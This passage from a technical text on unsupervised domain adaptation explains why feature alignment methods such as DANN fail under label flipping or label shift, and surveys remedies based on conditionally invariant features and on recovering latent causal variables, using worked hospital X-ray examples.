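Reverse validation, the method Ganin and colleagues use to choose training settings without target labels, doesn't catch the error either. The trained model labels the target inputs. A second model learns from those labels, adapts back to the source, and is tested against the true source labels. Under the x − 1 alignment, the first model labels every target input wrongly. If the second model aligns the domains in the same way, it reverses the labels again and scores perfectly.

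Covariate shift holds in this example, since a single function of x gives the label in both domains. It fails for Φ(x), because Φ maps some inputs with different labels, such as −0.2 and 1.8, to the same value. Merging inputs is hard to avoid, because although a representation that kept them all distinct would preserve the relationship with the label, an unrestricted domain classifier could then separate the domains as well as it could from x.

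### How alignment selects label-flipping features

Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with the label has opposite signs in source and target. Alignment can select such features over stable ones. This happens in the earlier linear example, where frailty X1 causes severity, severity affects brightness X2, and the target hospital stores its images as negatives.

Brightness and frailty each have the same distribution at both hospitals. Brightness has mean 0 and variance 3, and frailty has variance 1. But their covariance changes from 1 in the source to −1 in the target. A weighted sum b1X1 + b2X2 of frailty and brightness therefore has variance b1² + 3b2² + 2b1b2 in the source and b1² + 3b2² − 2b1b2 in the target. These variances are equal only if b1 or b2 is zero, so a representation that is a single weighted sum can be aligned exactly only if it leaves out frailty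 or brightness.

The learner then uses the source labels to choose between the two features. Predicting severity from brightness alone gives a source error of 0.67, and predicting it from frailty alone gives an error of 1, so the learner picks brightness. Its target error is then 6, compared with 3.5 for ERM, which averages the two features, and 2 for predicting zero for every patient. Alignment did worse than ERM because it excluded frailty, which had kept ERM's target error down.

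### When the label frequencies differ

Alignment can fail even when no feature's correlation with the label flips between domains. Suppose that 50% of patients at the source hospital have pneumonia, compared with 90% at the target. Perfect alignment gives the representation the same distribution at both hospitals, so any classifier that uses it diagnoses pneumonia in the same share of patients at each.

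At each hospital, r minus the true share of sick patients equals the rate of false alarms minus the rate of missed cases. The error rate is the sum of those two rates, so it is at least the gap between r and the true share. The source error is therefore at least |r − 0.5| and the target error at least |0.9 − r|. The two errors sum to at least 0.4 for any r. If the classifier makes no mistakes in the source, then r = 0.5, and for every 100 patients in the target it misses at least 40 who are sick.

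Alignment creates this error. A sign found in every sick patient and no healthy one would allow zero error at both hospitals. Alignment rules it out because it would appear in 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients, and alignment requires it to be equally common in both groups. With the prevalences in Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, the two hospitals' error rates under perfect alignment would add up to at least 33%. Calling every NIH patient healthy would be wrong for 1.2% of them.

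Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Write JS(Y) for the divergence between the label distributions of the two domains and JS(Φ) for that between the distributions of the representation. If JS(Y) ≥ JS(Φ), then

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (√JS(Y) − √JS(Φ))².

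For label frequencies of 50% and 90%, JS(Y) is about 0.147. Under perfect alignment, the bound is therefore about 0.07, less than a fifth of the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues' proof contains the inequality behind the direct argument, that the error is at least the gap between predicted and true label frequencies, but the bound loses most of its strength when that gap is converted into Jensen–Shannon terms.

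The direct argument also covers imperfect alignment. If the representation's distributions at the two hospitals differ by t in total variation, the shares of patients the model diagnoses as positive can differ by at most t, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.4 − t. A model can be perfect at both hospitals only if t is at least 0.4.

More elaborate forms of alignment don't avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues show that their bound still holds when the source and target have separate representation networks. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues extend the bound to any number of classes and to a variant of DANN whose domain classifier receives the representation combined with the model's predictions. They call such algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

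Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit collections with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, although accuracy on the source training data kept improving. To check whether the difference in label frequencies explained the decline, they removed 70% of the digits 0–4 from the source collection, MNIST, and the decline became stronger. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided most of the decline, but a developer without target labels cannot tell when accuracy peaks.

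### Why a feature's distribution changes

Causal reasoning explains these failures by asking which mechanism made the representation's distribution differ. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that distribution in domain e is

P_e(Φ) = P_e(sick) P_e(Φ | sick) + P_e(healthy) P_e(Φ | healthy).

Alignment makes the left-hand side equal across domains. In the interval example, it is equal even though both conditional distributions on the right-hand side have changed. If only the prevalence changes, the left-hand side changes for any useful sign of disease, so alignment penalises useful signs such as the damaged vessels in the retinopathy example.

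A new scanner and a higher prevalence can affect the same feature. Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia. The brightness of a shadow on the image is normally distributed with variance 1 in each group, and its mean is 1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in healthy patients. Diagnosing pneumonia when the brightness is above 0 is wrong for 16% of patients. The target's scanner makes every image two units brighter. As a simple form of alignment, the developer shifts the target images so that their mean brightness matches the source's.

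| Share of target patients who are sick | Mean brightness before alignment | Error without alignment | Error with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 42% | 16% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 9% | 38% |

In the first row, the scanner accounts for the whole difference between the hospitals, and alignment fully corrects for it. In the second row, the scanner adds 2.0 to the mean and the extra sick patients add 0.8, and alignment subtracts both. Subtracting only the scanner's 2.0 would have given an error of 16% again. The developer needs to remove the change in how the disease produces the image but keep the change in how common the disease is, and can't separate the two using only the average brightness of unlabelled images.

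### When alignment works

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces J with the average difference between the source and target probabilities of the label given the input. Under covariate shift this term is zero, so a low source error and closely matched distributions guarantee a low target error. For a learned representation, the bound compares the probabilities of the label given Φ(X) instead. If these agree and the alignment is perfect, Φ(X) has both predictive and marginal invariance, so the target error equals the source error. As before, both properties can hold only if the label frequencies are equal.

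Ganin and colleagues' simplest demonstration seems to fit these conditions. The source consists of two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target is a fresh sample rotated by 35°. A standard network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified every point in both domains correctly. The classes are equally common in each domain, and the rotation is small enough for each crescent to stay closest to its own counterpart. A rotation of 180° about the centre of the pattern would have swapped the crescents, so the target inputs would have looked just like the source inputs but with every label reversed.

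Developers still have practical reasons to try alignment. It needs only one labelled source domain, and Ganin and colleagues' version adds a few standard layers and the reversal layer to almost any feed-forward network. According to Wu and colleagues, many practitioners prefer alignment because it can predict better in the target than methods that use only features stable across several source domains. Those methods may discard much useful information. But Wu and colleagues also note that alignment sometimes does much worse than ERM. To address label flipping, they align the representation jointly with conditionally invariant components learned from several labelled sources.

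## Adapting with features whose distribution given the label is stable

A developer can distinguish the effect of a new scanner from that of a higher disease prevalence if at least one sign of the disease is a conditionally invariant component (CIC). A CIC is a feature whose distribution given the label is the same in every source domain and in the target. If shadows are such a sign and are more common in the target X-rays, the scanner cannot be the reason, so more of the patients must be sick. A feature that is useless for diagnosis can also be a CIC, so adaptation needs CICs that predict the label.

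### Finding the stable features

Wu and colleagues explain where CICs come from with an anticausal model, X = f_e(Y) + noise. Each domain e has its own label frequencies and its own function f_e, but the noise is independent of the label and has the same distribution everywhere. An effect of the label is a CIC if its part of f_e is the same in every domain. One of their examples has three features, each with noise of variance 1. In hospital terms, their averages are:

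| Feature | Source: healthy / sick | Target: healthy / sick | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shadow | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | CIC |
| Contrast | −1 / 1 | 0 / 2 | shifted, but still useful |
| Brightness | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | label-flipping |

If half of the patients are sick at both hospitals, brightness has the same overall distribution at both, so alignment (DIP) can select it.

The conditional invariant penalty (CIP) is a method for estimating CICs from two or more labelled source domains. It minimises the average source risk plus λ times the average distance between

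P_m(Φ(X) | Y = y) and P_m′(Φ(X) | Y = y)

over all labels y and all pairs of source domains m and m′. The distance can be as simple as the squared difference between the two means. CIP does not use target inputs, so it is also a method for domain generalisation.

The source domains must differ in enough ways to expose every unstable feature. Wu and colleagues show that if the shifts are additive, can occur in d directions and are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a number of source domains proportional to d is enough with high probability. In their simulation, five of ten features shifted. With two source domains, a linear CIP model was right in 85.1% of source cases and 50.6% of target cases, the latter no better than chance. With seven source domains, the figures were 80.0% and 78.6%. A small neural network reached only 63.8% in the target with eight source domains and needed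 32 to reach 78.4%.

### Correcting for the label frequencies

Suppose that a classifier built on CICs flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones in the source. In the target it flags 41% of all cases. As in the earlier label-shift example, the 90% and the 20% still hold there, so the share π of positive cases must satisfy

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41,

which gives π = 0.3. If half of the source cases are positive, each positive source case should receive a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and each negative one a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

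The weights raise the classifier's source error from 15% to 17%, which is its error in the target. A stricter classifier that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives would have the same unweighted source error, but a weighted error of 13%. Training on the weighted data therefore favours the stricter classifier, which has the lower error in the target.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each predicted class i:

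P_target(h = i) = Σ_j P_source(h = i, Y = j) · w_j.

Here h is the classifier's prediction and w_j is the weight for class j. The equations have a unique solution if the matrix of source probabilities is invertible. A weak classifier makes the solution sensitive to errors in the flagged share. In the example, the classifier's two flagging rates differ by 70 percentage points, so an error of one point in the flagged share changes the estimate of π by about 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the same error would change the estimate by ten points.

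This calculation requires only the classifier's output to have a stable distribution given the label, whereas ordinary label shift assumes this of the whole input. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the term "generalised label shift" for the weaker assumption that some representation has a stable distribution given the label, while the label frequencies may change. They don't establish that their algorithms reliably find such a representation. Wu and colleagues try to fill this gap by using several labelled sources.

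Their method, importance-weighted CIP (IW-CIP), has three steps. It trains a CIP classifier, uses that classifier's predictions to calculate weights for each source domain, and then trains a new classifier on the weighted data with the same penalty. For any classifier h on a representation Φ, they prove that

R_T(h) ≤ R_w(h) + W + Ψ.

R_w(h) is the weighted source risk, and W is the average, over source domains, of the largest error in the weights. Ψ measures how far Φ is from conditional invariance. It is the largest difference between the target and any source in how often a classifier on Φ predicts a given class for cases with the same label. The learner can estimate only the first term, because W and Ψ depend on the target labels.

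Wu and colleagues bound Ψ by assuming normally distributed noise, a linear representation and additive shifts. They also require the target's shift to lie in directions in which the sources differ, and not to be much larger than the differences between the sources. In a further special case, with two equally common classes in the target, the error of the best classifier on CICs approaches that of the best possible target classifier exponentially fast as the number of stable features grows.

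The evidence for the correction is mixed. In one simulation, half of the source cases and 10% of the target cases were positive, and six of nine features shifted. Target accuracy was 75.7% with CIP and 90.4% with IW-CIP. But labelling every target case negative would have given 90%, and IW-CIP's accuracy in the balanced source domains was only 50.3%, so it seems to have labelled nearly every case negative.

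CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was a more realistic test. The task was to recognise smiles, which appeared in half of the source photographs and in either 25% or 75% of the target ones. The correction improved CIP by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points in three settings. It improved ERM by 1.3 or 1.4 points when the weights came from an ordinary classifier, so the CICs made no clear difference there.

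### When alignment beats ordinary training

Whether DIP helps depends on the causal direction and on whether the label distribution shifts. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) compares the methods when all equations are linear and the label is a number. It proves that DIP has low target error in anticausal problems if the label distribution does not shift. DIP fails to beat a model trained only on source data if the label distribution shifts, if the inputs cause the label, or if some inputs are causes and others are effects.

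A small anticausal example shows why a label shift matters. Severity Y has mean 0 and variance 1 at the source hospital, and two measurements of it are X1 = Y + N1 and X2 = Y + N2, with independent noise of variance 1. The target hospital's equipment adds 3 to X1, so X2 is the only CIC. Here DIP uses a single weighted sum of the measurements with the same mean at both hospitals. The mean squared errors in the target are:

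| Predictor | Mean severity still 0 | Mean severity rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, (X1 + X2)/3 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| DIP | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| CIC only, X2/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| CIC only, corrected for the label shift | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the mean severity stays at 0, DIP can match the means only by dropping X1, which is the right choice. If the mean severity rises to 1, X1 averages 4 in the target and X2 averages 1, so DIP uses a multiple of X1 − 4X2. This difference cancels the rise in severity along with the equipment's effect. The corrected predictor instead estimates the rise from the average of X2.

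Chen and Bühlmann's own method, CIRM, also builds on conditional invariance. It can do better than DIP when the label distribution shifts or when the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. Their theory covers only regression, but they also ran experiments on classification. They conclude that before choosing a method, a developer needs to know the causal direction and whether the label distribution has shifted.

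### Exposing a failed model without target labels

CICs can also serve as a check on other methods. Let h be any classifier, such as one trained with DIP, and let h_inv be a classifier built on CICs. Write r for the source error of h_inv, and D_S and D_T for the rates at which the two classifiers disagree in the source and the target. If the label frequencies are the same in both domains, Wu and colleagues prove that

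R_T(h) ≥ R_S(h) + D_T − D_S − 2r.

A developer can estimate every term on the right-hand side without target labels. The proof uses the fact that wherever h_inv is correct, h is wrong exactly when the two disagree. The error rate of h and the disagreement rate therefore differ by at most the error rate of h_inv, which is r in both domains because h_inv is conditionally invariant.

If h has a source error of 2% and h_inv one of 5%, and they disagree on 6% of source cases and 70% of target cases, then h must have a target error of at least 56%. If h_inv instead had an error of 20% and disagreed with h on 20% of source cases, the bound would be only 12%.

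The same argument gives a simpler bound, R_T(h) ≥ D_T − r, which is never weaker. It gives 65% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Wu and colleagues tested their bound on DIP models with different penalty strengths. In a simulation where CIP was about 80% accurate, the bound was too loose to reveal DIP's failures. On rotated handwritten digits, where CIP was more accurate, the bound closely tracked the models' actual accuracy and showed that strong penalties could lead DIP to rely on a label-flipping feature, a white bar in the corner of the image.

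When h_inv is weak overall, a developer can apply the check only to the cases where h_inv is most confident. In the simulation, this brought the estimated accuracy of some DIP models below 50%. The choice of cases must depend only on the CICs, as it does here, because otherwise the error of h_inv on those cases could differ between domains. A good result on these cases is not evidence of accuracy on the others.

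### Aligning jointly with the stable features

Wu and colleagues propose JointDIP as a remedy for label flipping. Unlike DIP, it aligns the joint distribution of Φ(X) and the CICs, which it takes from an earlier run of CIP.

Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are sick, and a CIC again flags 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The bright patch from the earlier example appears in half of the X-rays at each hospital, so DIP can use it, even though it appears in 80% of the sick at the source and only 20% at the target. But if the flag and the patch are independent given disease status, 38% of source X-rays have both and only 17% of target X-rays do. JointDIP therefore has to leave the patch out.

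Wu and colleagues prove that JointDIP's representation is conditionally invariant if the anticausal model holds, all classes are equally common in both domains, the representation is linear, the alignment is exact, and the CICs are a linear function of the input with a different mean for each class. A similar result covers non-linear CICs under a condition on their higher moments. In the linear case, if the representation has at least as many dimensions as the CICs, JointDIP's target risk is no higher than that of the best classifier on the CICs alone. The risk can be lower because JointDIP may keep features that are stable between one source and the target but not across all the sources.

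The image experiments compare average accuracy in the target:

| Target | ERM | CIP | DIP | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA I | 77.2% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| CelebA II | 83.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| CelebA III | 89.6% | 89.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17, separate unlabelled images | 70.3% | 71.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Camelyon17, test images without labels | 70.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
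| DomainNet, infographics | 64.7% | 64.9% | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| DomainNet, paintings | 81.1% | 79.5% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| DomainNet, mean of six targets | 80.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

In the CelebA experiments, Wu and colleagues controlled how strongly smiling correlated with an open mouth and with the photograph being in colour rather than black and white. DIP and JointDIP each used a single source. In settings I and III, the correlation between smiling and an open mouth was 0.9 in that source and −0.9 in the target, and JointDIP beat DIP by 5.3 and 6.7 points. In setting II, where the correlation only changed from 0.5 to −0.5, JointDIP had no advantage. Combining the CIP and DIP penalties by adding them gave 92.9% in setting III, better than JointDIP, but only 77.6% in setting I.

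Camelyon17 contains lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals were sources, one supplied validation data and one was the target. With the separate unlabelled images, JointDIP led DIP by 1.5 points over ten runs, but the standard deviations were 5.2 and 8.2 points. Part of DIP's and JointDIP's lead over CIP may come from training on images with altered colours, which CIP didn't do. Most of the separate images contain no tumour, while half of the test images contain one. Aligning with the test images instead avoided this mismatch and raised DIP's accuracy by 7.5 points, far more than the CICs did.

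DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, and the task was to tell furniture from mammals. JointDIP did clearly better than DIP on paintings and clearly worse on infographics, and their means over the six styles were the same. CIP was no better than ERM on average. These results support using CICs against strong label flipping, but they do not show a general advantage.

### Keeping the unstable features for later

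Jiang and Veitch also start from anticausal problems, but their method retains the unstable features in a separate part of the model. Like Wang and Veitch, they assume that spurious factors Z, such as the lighting of a photograph, correlate with the label only through a hidden common cause. Their method, ACTIR, learns two functions from several labelled sources. One, g, should depend only on the parts of the input that Z doesn't affect, and the other, h, only on the parts that it does. The prediction in domain e is

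f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e h(X),

where the matrix M_e can differ between domains and g cannot.

The learner never observes Z, so it needs another way to separate the two parts. In the causal model, g(X) and h(X) must be independent among cases with the same label. For example, damaged blood vessels and a bright photograph should be unrelated among patients who have retinopathy. Testing full independence is hard, so training penalises violations of the weaker condition that the average of g(X) · (h(X) − E[h(X) | Y]) is zero. A second penalty, similar to the one in IRM, encourages each M_e to be optimal in its own source domain. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that these conditions don't guarantee the correct separation.

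ACTIR's fixed predictor g needs no labels from a new domain, but adapting to that domain takes a few labelled examples, which are used to retrain the final linear layer. Only g can therefore be used for UDA. JointDIP is designed to recover useful unstable features from unlabelled target inputs, but this requires stronger assumptions.

### When stability ends at the source domains

CIP can check whether a feature is stable only across the sources. Suppose the target's scanner in the earlier calculation raises the share of negative cases that the classifier flags from 20% to 35%. If the classifier flags 41% of all cases, then 11% are positive, but the learner still calculates 30%. The learner could detect a problem from the target inputs only if the classifier flagged less than 20% or more than 90% of them, because no prevalence could produce such a share at the source rates.

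The published accuracies are a partial test. If the label frequencies are equal and CIP has found true CICs, its accuracy should be the same in source and target. It fell from 89.1% to 76.6% in CelebA I, from 92.7% to 83.7% in CelebA II, and from 99.4% to 89.1% on the rotated digits with the white bar. Overfitting may explain some of these drops, but the digits also violated the theory's condition on the size of the shift. The source images were rotated by between −15° and 45°, and the target images by 60°.

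Such a shift also undermines the check on other models. A perfect classifier would have disagreed with CIP on 0.6% of source digits and 10.9% of target digits, so the bound would have implied a target error of at least 9%. Wu and colleagues give a corrected bound with an extra term for departures from conditional invariance, but calculating that term requires target labels.

Methods that rely on conditionally invariant components (CICs) can do worse than methods that ignore them when no CICs exist. In a simulation where every feature shifted but the label frequencies did not, DIP reached 87.6% accuracy in the target domain. Using CIP to correct for a supposed label shift reduced this to 54.3%. Methods that recover hidden causal variables try to avoid the problem by modelling how the domains change, but they require other assumptions.

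### Choosing a model without target labels

A developer has to choose among the methods in this section and choose at least one setting for each, such as the strength λ of its penalty. Accuracy on held-out source data is a good guide to these choices only if the target resembles the sources. Holding out a whole source domain has the same weakness if that domain differs from the target. In Camelyon17, the validation images came from a fourth hospital. Of the five methods trained only on source data, the one with the lowest validation accuracy had the highest accuracy at the target hospital.

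In their other experiments, Wu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using labels for 10% of the target cases, or 2,000 photographs in each CelebA setting. They recognise that using all the target labels would contradict the purpose of UDA, but a developer doing UDA would not have even 10%. Choosing this way may also have favoured JointDIP on CelebA, where the search covered 25 combinations of hyperparameters for JointDIP and five options for DIP. On the digits with the white bar, it probably hid the failures that the bound exposed. DIP's reported accuracy is 91.0%, although some of the hyperparameters in the search led it to rely on the bar.

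How settings are chosen can matter as much as the method. In the simulation where 10% of target cases were positive, choosing IRM's settings separately for each of ten data sets, instead of once for all of them, raised its average accuracy from 71.9% to 86.7%.

The CIC bound can rule out a very inaccurate model, but it rarely shows which of several good models is best. If h_inv has an error of r and another model h disagrees with it on a fraction D_T of target cases, the error of h could be anywhere from D_T − r to D_T + r. With r = 10% and D_T = 12%, that range is 2% to 22%. Choosing the model with the least disagreement doesn't help either, because h_inv has zero disagreement with itself and would always be chosen, even when another model uses better features.

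Wu and colleagues suggest that experts review cases where the two classifiers disagree and h_inv is confident. For a yes-or-no label, exactly one classifier is right in each disagreement, so a random sample of all the disagreements is enough to estimate which has the lower target error. If the classifiers disagree on 12% of 1,000 X-rays, an expert has to read at most 120.

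## Recovering hidden causal variables to predict in an unlabelled domain

No single pixel of an X-ray causes pneumonia or results from it. A causal graph for images therefore needs hidden variables, such as the size of a shadow or the exposure of the image, which generate the pixels and have causal links to the diagnosis. Methods based on CICs rely on features that are stable everywhere. A learner that recovered the hidden variables could also use features that change, by working out which mechanisms differ in the target domain and estimating the differences from unlabelled images.

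### What it means to identify hidden variables

These methods assume that an image X is g(Z), where Z is the set of hidden variables and g is an unknown function. They also assume that g is invertible, so the image contains all the information in Z, and that g is the same in every domain. A new scanner must therefore count as a change in a hidden variable, such as exposure, rather than in g.

The learner fits its own version of g, which gives it estimates Ẑ of the hidden variables. The hidden variables are identifiable if every version that reproduces the observed distributions gives equivalent estimates. Under component-wise identifiability, each estimate is an invertible function of one true variable. For example, an estimate could be the logarithm of a shadow's size. Under subspace (or block) identifiability, a group of estimates is an invertible function of a group of true variables,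 but each estimate may depend on several variables in that group.

A single domain is not enough even in simple cases. Suppose that shadow size Z1 and exposure Z2 are independent at hospital A, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

U1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and U2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2

are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they determine the image just as well. No number of X-rays from hospital A can show that Z1 and Z2 are the real variables. If g may be non-linear, there are many more such alternatives.

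At a second hospital, B, exposure varies more, with a variance of 4. Z1 and Z2 are still independent there, but U1 and U2 have a covariance of 1.5. A learner that requires independence at both hospitals will reject U1 and U2. If g is linear, these two hospitals are enough to identify the hidden variables up to their order and scale. A non-linear g requires more domains, because the learner must also rule out curved transformations.

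### Modelling the parts that change

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* set out the general strategy for features that the learner already has. The learner builds a graph from several source domains and marks which modules of the joint distribution change between them. Each changing module, such as P(shadow | pneumonia, heart failure), has a parameter θ with a different value in each domain. The learner uses the values of θ in the sources as prior knowledge about its value in the target, and infers the target labels by Bayesian inference. If only the prevalence and the scanner's sensitivity vary among the sources, for example, the learner needs to estimate only those two modules in the target.

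For images, the learner has to recover the variables as well. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called iMSDA that divides the hidden variables into two groups. The invariant variables Z_c have the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of the n_s changing variables Z_s, such as the background of a photograph, differs between domains. Each changing variable is a monotonic function of a generic version of itself, z_s = f_e(z̃_s), and only the function differs between domains. The label depends on Z_c and Z̃_s, so once the learner has recovered Z_s and reversed f_e, a single classifier works in every domain. In the earlier example of a scanner that adds two units of brightness, reversing f_e means subtracting them.

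Kong and colleagues prove that the changing variables are identifiable component by component and the invariant ones as a block. They assume that the hidden variables are independent within each domain. The main step of the proof compares each domain e with a reference domain and gives, for every pair of different estimates ẑ_k and ẑ_l, the equation

Σ_i [ a_i(e) · (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) + b_i(e) · ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l ] = 0.

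Here a_i is the difference between the two domains in the second derivative of the log density of z_i, and b_i is the difference in the first derivative. Both are zero for the invariant variables, so the sum has two unknowns for each changing variable. With 2n_s linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero, so no changing variable depends on more than one estimate. Each equation uses one domain besides the reference, so the proof needs 2n_s + 1 domains. The equations involve only inputs, so the unlabelled target domain counts towards this total.

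Because Z_c and Z̃_s have the same distribution in every domain, iMSDA is a restricted form of alignment. Unlike DANN, it can only transform each changing variable separately and monotonically. This rules out many wrong alignments, but not all. For example, if the target hospital stores its images as negatives, f_e is decreasing, and we cannot tell from unlabelled brightness values whether to reverse their order. The model also requires label frequencies to be equal across domains. Otherwise, like other alignment methods, it would remove a difference in prevalence along with the effect of the scanner.

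*Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of equal label frequencies. In its model, hidden "content" variables cause the label, and P(Y | content) stays the same while the distribution of the content changes. Liu and colleagues call this latent covariate shift. The content also causes the image's "style", which is why style correlates with the label. They justify the causal direction from content to label by arguing that their label is the annotation an expert makes from the image, not the disease that shaped the image.

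They also show that the complete model is not identifiable. Suppose content is c, style is s = c + n, where n is independent noise, and the image is f(c, s). The same images would result if style were s = n and the image were f(c, c + s). In the first model content affects style, and in the second it affects the image directly, but no data can distinguish them. But prediction requires only the content. With enough domains, the learner can recover the independent noise terms behind content and style, and the source labels show which of them belong to the content.

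The 2022 paper describes the content as identifiable "up to scaling". The published version, *Latent Covariate Shift* (Liu et al., 2025), claims only block identifiability. This weaker result is still enough for prediction, because a classifier that uses the whole block can compensate for any invertible transformation of it.

### Why the label's Markov blanket is not enough

Ng and colleagues allow changes anywhere in the causal graph. The graph is the same in every domain, but each equation has its own parameters θ, which may differ:

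X = g(Z),
Z_i = f_i(parents of Z_i, noise; θ_i),
Y = f_Y(parents of Y, noise; θ_Y).

They illustrate this with pictures that may or may not show a horse. The horse's head is a parent of the label, a saddle is a child, and background elements may be spouses or lie outside the Markov blanket. As in Liu and colleagues' model, treating the head as a cause makes sense if people labelled the pictures by looking at them.

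The Markov blanket seems the obvious thing to recover, since it contains all the information in the image about the label. *Learning causal representations for robust domain adaptation* (2020) notes that the blanket is unique under faithfulness. Yin, Wang and colleagues apply the blanket to domain generalisation in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*. They see no consensus in that field on which causal variables a model should use.

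The Markov blanket of Y is enough to predict Y in the target domain if the shift does not change P(Y | blanket). *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which the blanket consists only of Y's direct causes. The relationship between these causes and Y is the same in every domain, and a large shift affects only variables outside the blanket. A classifier trained on the blanket in the source domain therefore also works in the target domain.

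Ng and colleagues prove that a learner with enough source domains can recover the blanket as a block, but they show that this is often not enough to determine the target labels. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a patient at B with a shadow had an 80% chance of pneumonia under covariate shift, as when the shadow causes the label, and a 57% chance under label shift, as when the label causes the shadow. The blanket consists of the shadow in both cases, so recovering it does not determine which probability is correct.

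### Separating parents, children and spouses

Their solution is to recover the three groups separately. The probability of a label y in the target τ is then

P_τ(y | X) ∝ P_τ(children | y, spouses) · P_τ(y | parents).

In the pneumonia graph, the first factor is the probability of the shadow under each diagnosis, and the second is the risk of pneumonia for a patient of a certain frailty. Suppose that 60% of frail patients have pneumonia. Among patients without heart failure, a shadow appears in 80% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. A frail patient with a shadow but no heart failure then has an 86% chance of pneumonia. If heart failure raises the two rates to 90% and 60%, the chance is 69% for a frail patient with both a shadow and heart failure. The formula assumes that frailty affects the shadow only through pneumonia, and that heart failure carries no information about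 pneumonia once frailty is known.

Both factors may differ in the target, and the learner has no labels there from which to estimate them. But it can observe how the children vary with the parents and spouses, which combines the two factors:

P_τ(children | parents, spouses) = Σ_y P_τ(y | parents) · P_τ(children | y, spouses).

In general, many pairs of factors give the same sum. Ng and colleagues restrict the possibilities by assuming that the distribution of the children changes in only a few ways, which the learner can discover from enough source domains.

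The earlier scanner example shows how such a restriction helps. Brightness had a variance of 1 within each group and averaged 1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy. Its average of 2.8 in the target did not show how much came from the scanner and how much from the extra sick patients. If the learner knows from the sources that scanners move both groups by the same amount, it can use the shape of the distribution as well. Three explanations give the right average:

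| Share of target patients who are sick | Scanner adds | Variance of brightness | Longer tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.00 | neither |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.36 | dark side |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.36 | bright side |

The target images have a variance of 1.36 and a longer tail on the dark side, so only the second explanation fits.

Ng and colleagues' theorem is more general, because it lets the distribution in each class change in its own way. This requires another assumption, that the possible distributions for different classes are linearly independent. If the sick and the healthy could each shift by any amount, the larger group in the target could be either the sick or the healthy. The assumption holds if neither group can shift by as much as one unit, because the mean of the sick then stays above 0 and the mean of the healthy stays below 0. It rules out a shift of 2 here, although Ng and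 colleagues call it "rather mild".

### The pneumonia graph as a test case

To separate the three groups, the theorem also restricts the Markov network, an undirected graph that links each variable to its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects. A variable's "intimate neighbours" are those linked both to it and to all its other neighbours. Any intimate neighbour of a parent must also be a parent, and likewise for children and spouses. Otherwise the learner may be unable to disentangle the two variables. Ng and colleagues expect intimate neighbours to be rare in practice.

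The pneumonia graph, M ← F → Y → S ← H, breaks this rule. The shadow S and heart failure H are linked to each other and to pneumonia Y, so each is an intimate neighbour of the other. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner can separate them, even though S is a child of Y and H is a spouse.

More hidden variables can solve the problem, though they also require more domains. If heart failure also enlarges the heart on the image, and the shadow also blurs the edge of the diaphragm, each has a neighbour that the other lacks, which can make the graph easier to disentangle.

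The theorem guarantees only that a division into the right groups exists, and gives no rule for telling which group is which. In the graph F → Y → S, for instance, the Markov network links frailty and the shadow to pneumonia in the same way.

### How many domains the theorems require

With n hidden variables, Ng and colleagues' theorem requires

2n + (number of edges) + 1

source domains, where the edges are the links between hidden variables in the Markov network. The count is higher than for iMSDA because all n variables enter the equations, not just the changing ones, and because each link adds an unknown. Four hidden variables with four links need 13 source domains. The enlarged pneumonia graph has six hidden variables (frailty, the scanner mark, the shadow, heart failure, the enlarged heart and the blurred diaphragm) and four links, so it needs 17 hospitals with diagnoses.

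These domains must also differ enough that the changes between them together affect every hidden variable, either through its own equation or through that of one of its effects. Each move from one domain to another may change only a few mechanisms. For a normally distributed variable with no links to others, both the mean and the variance must change. A second condition, sufficient variation across classes, is easier to meet because every source domain allows comparisons between several classes.

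PACS, a standard dataset for testing these methods, contains pictures in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Using one style as the target leaves three source domains. By Ng and colleagues' formula, three are enough for only one hidden variable, so a model cannot include both a parent and a child of the label. Kong and colleagues' model of PACS had 64 hidden variables, for which Ng and colleagues' theorem would require at least 129 source domains.

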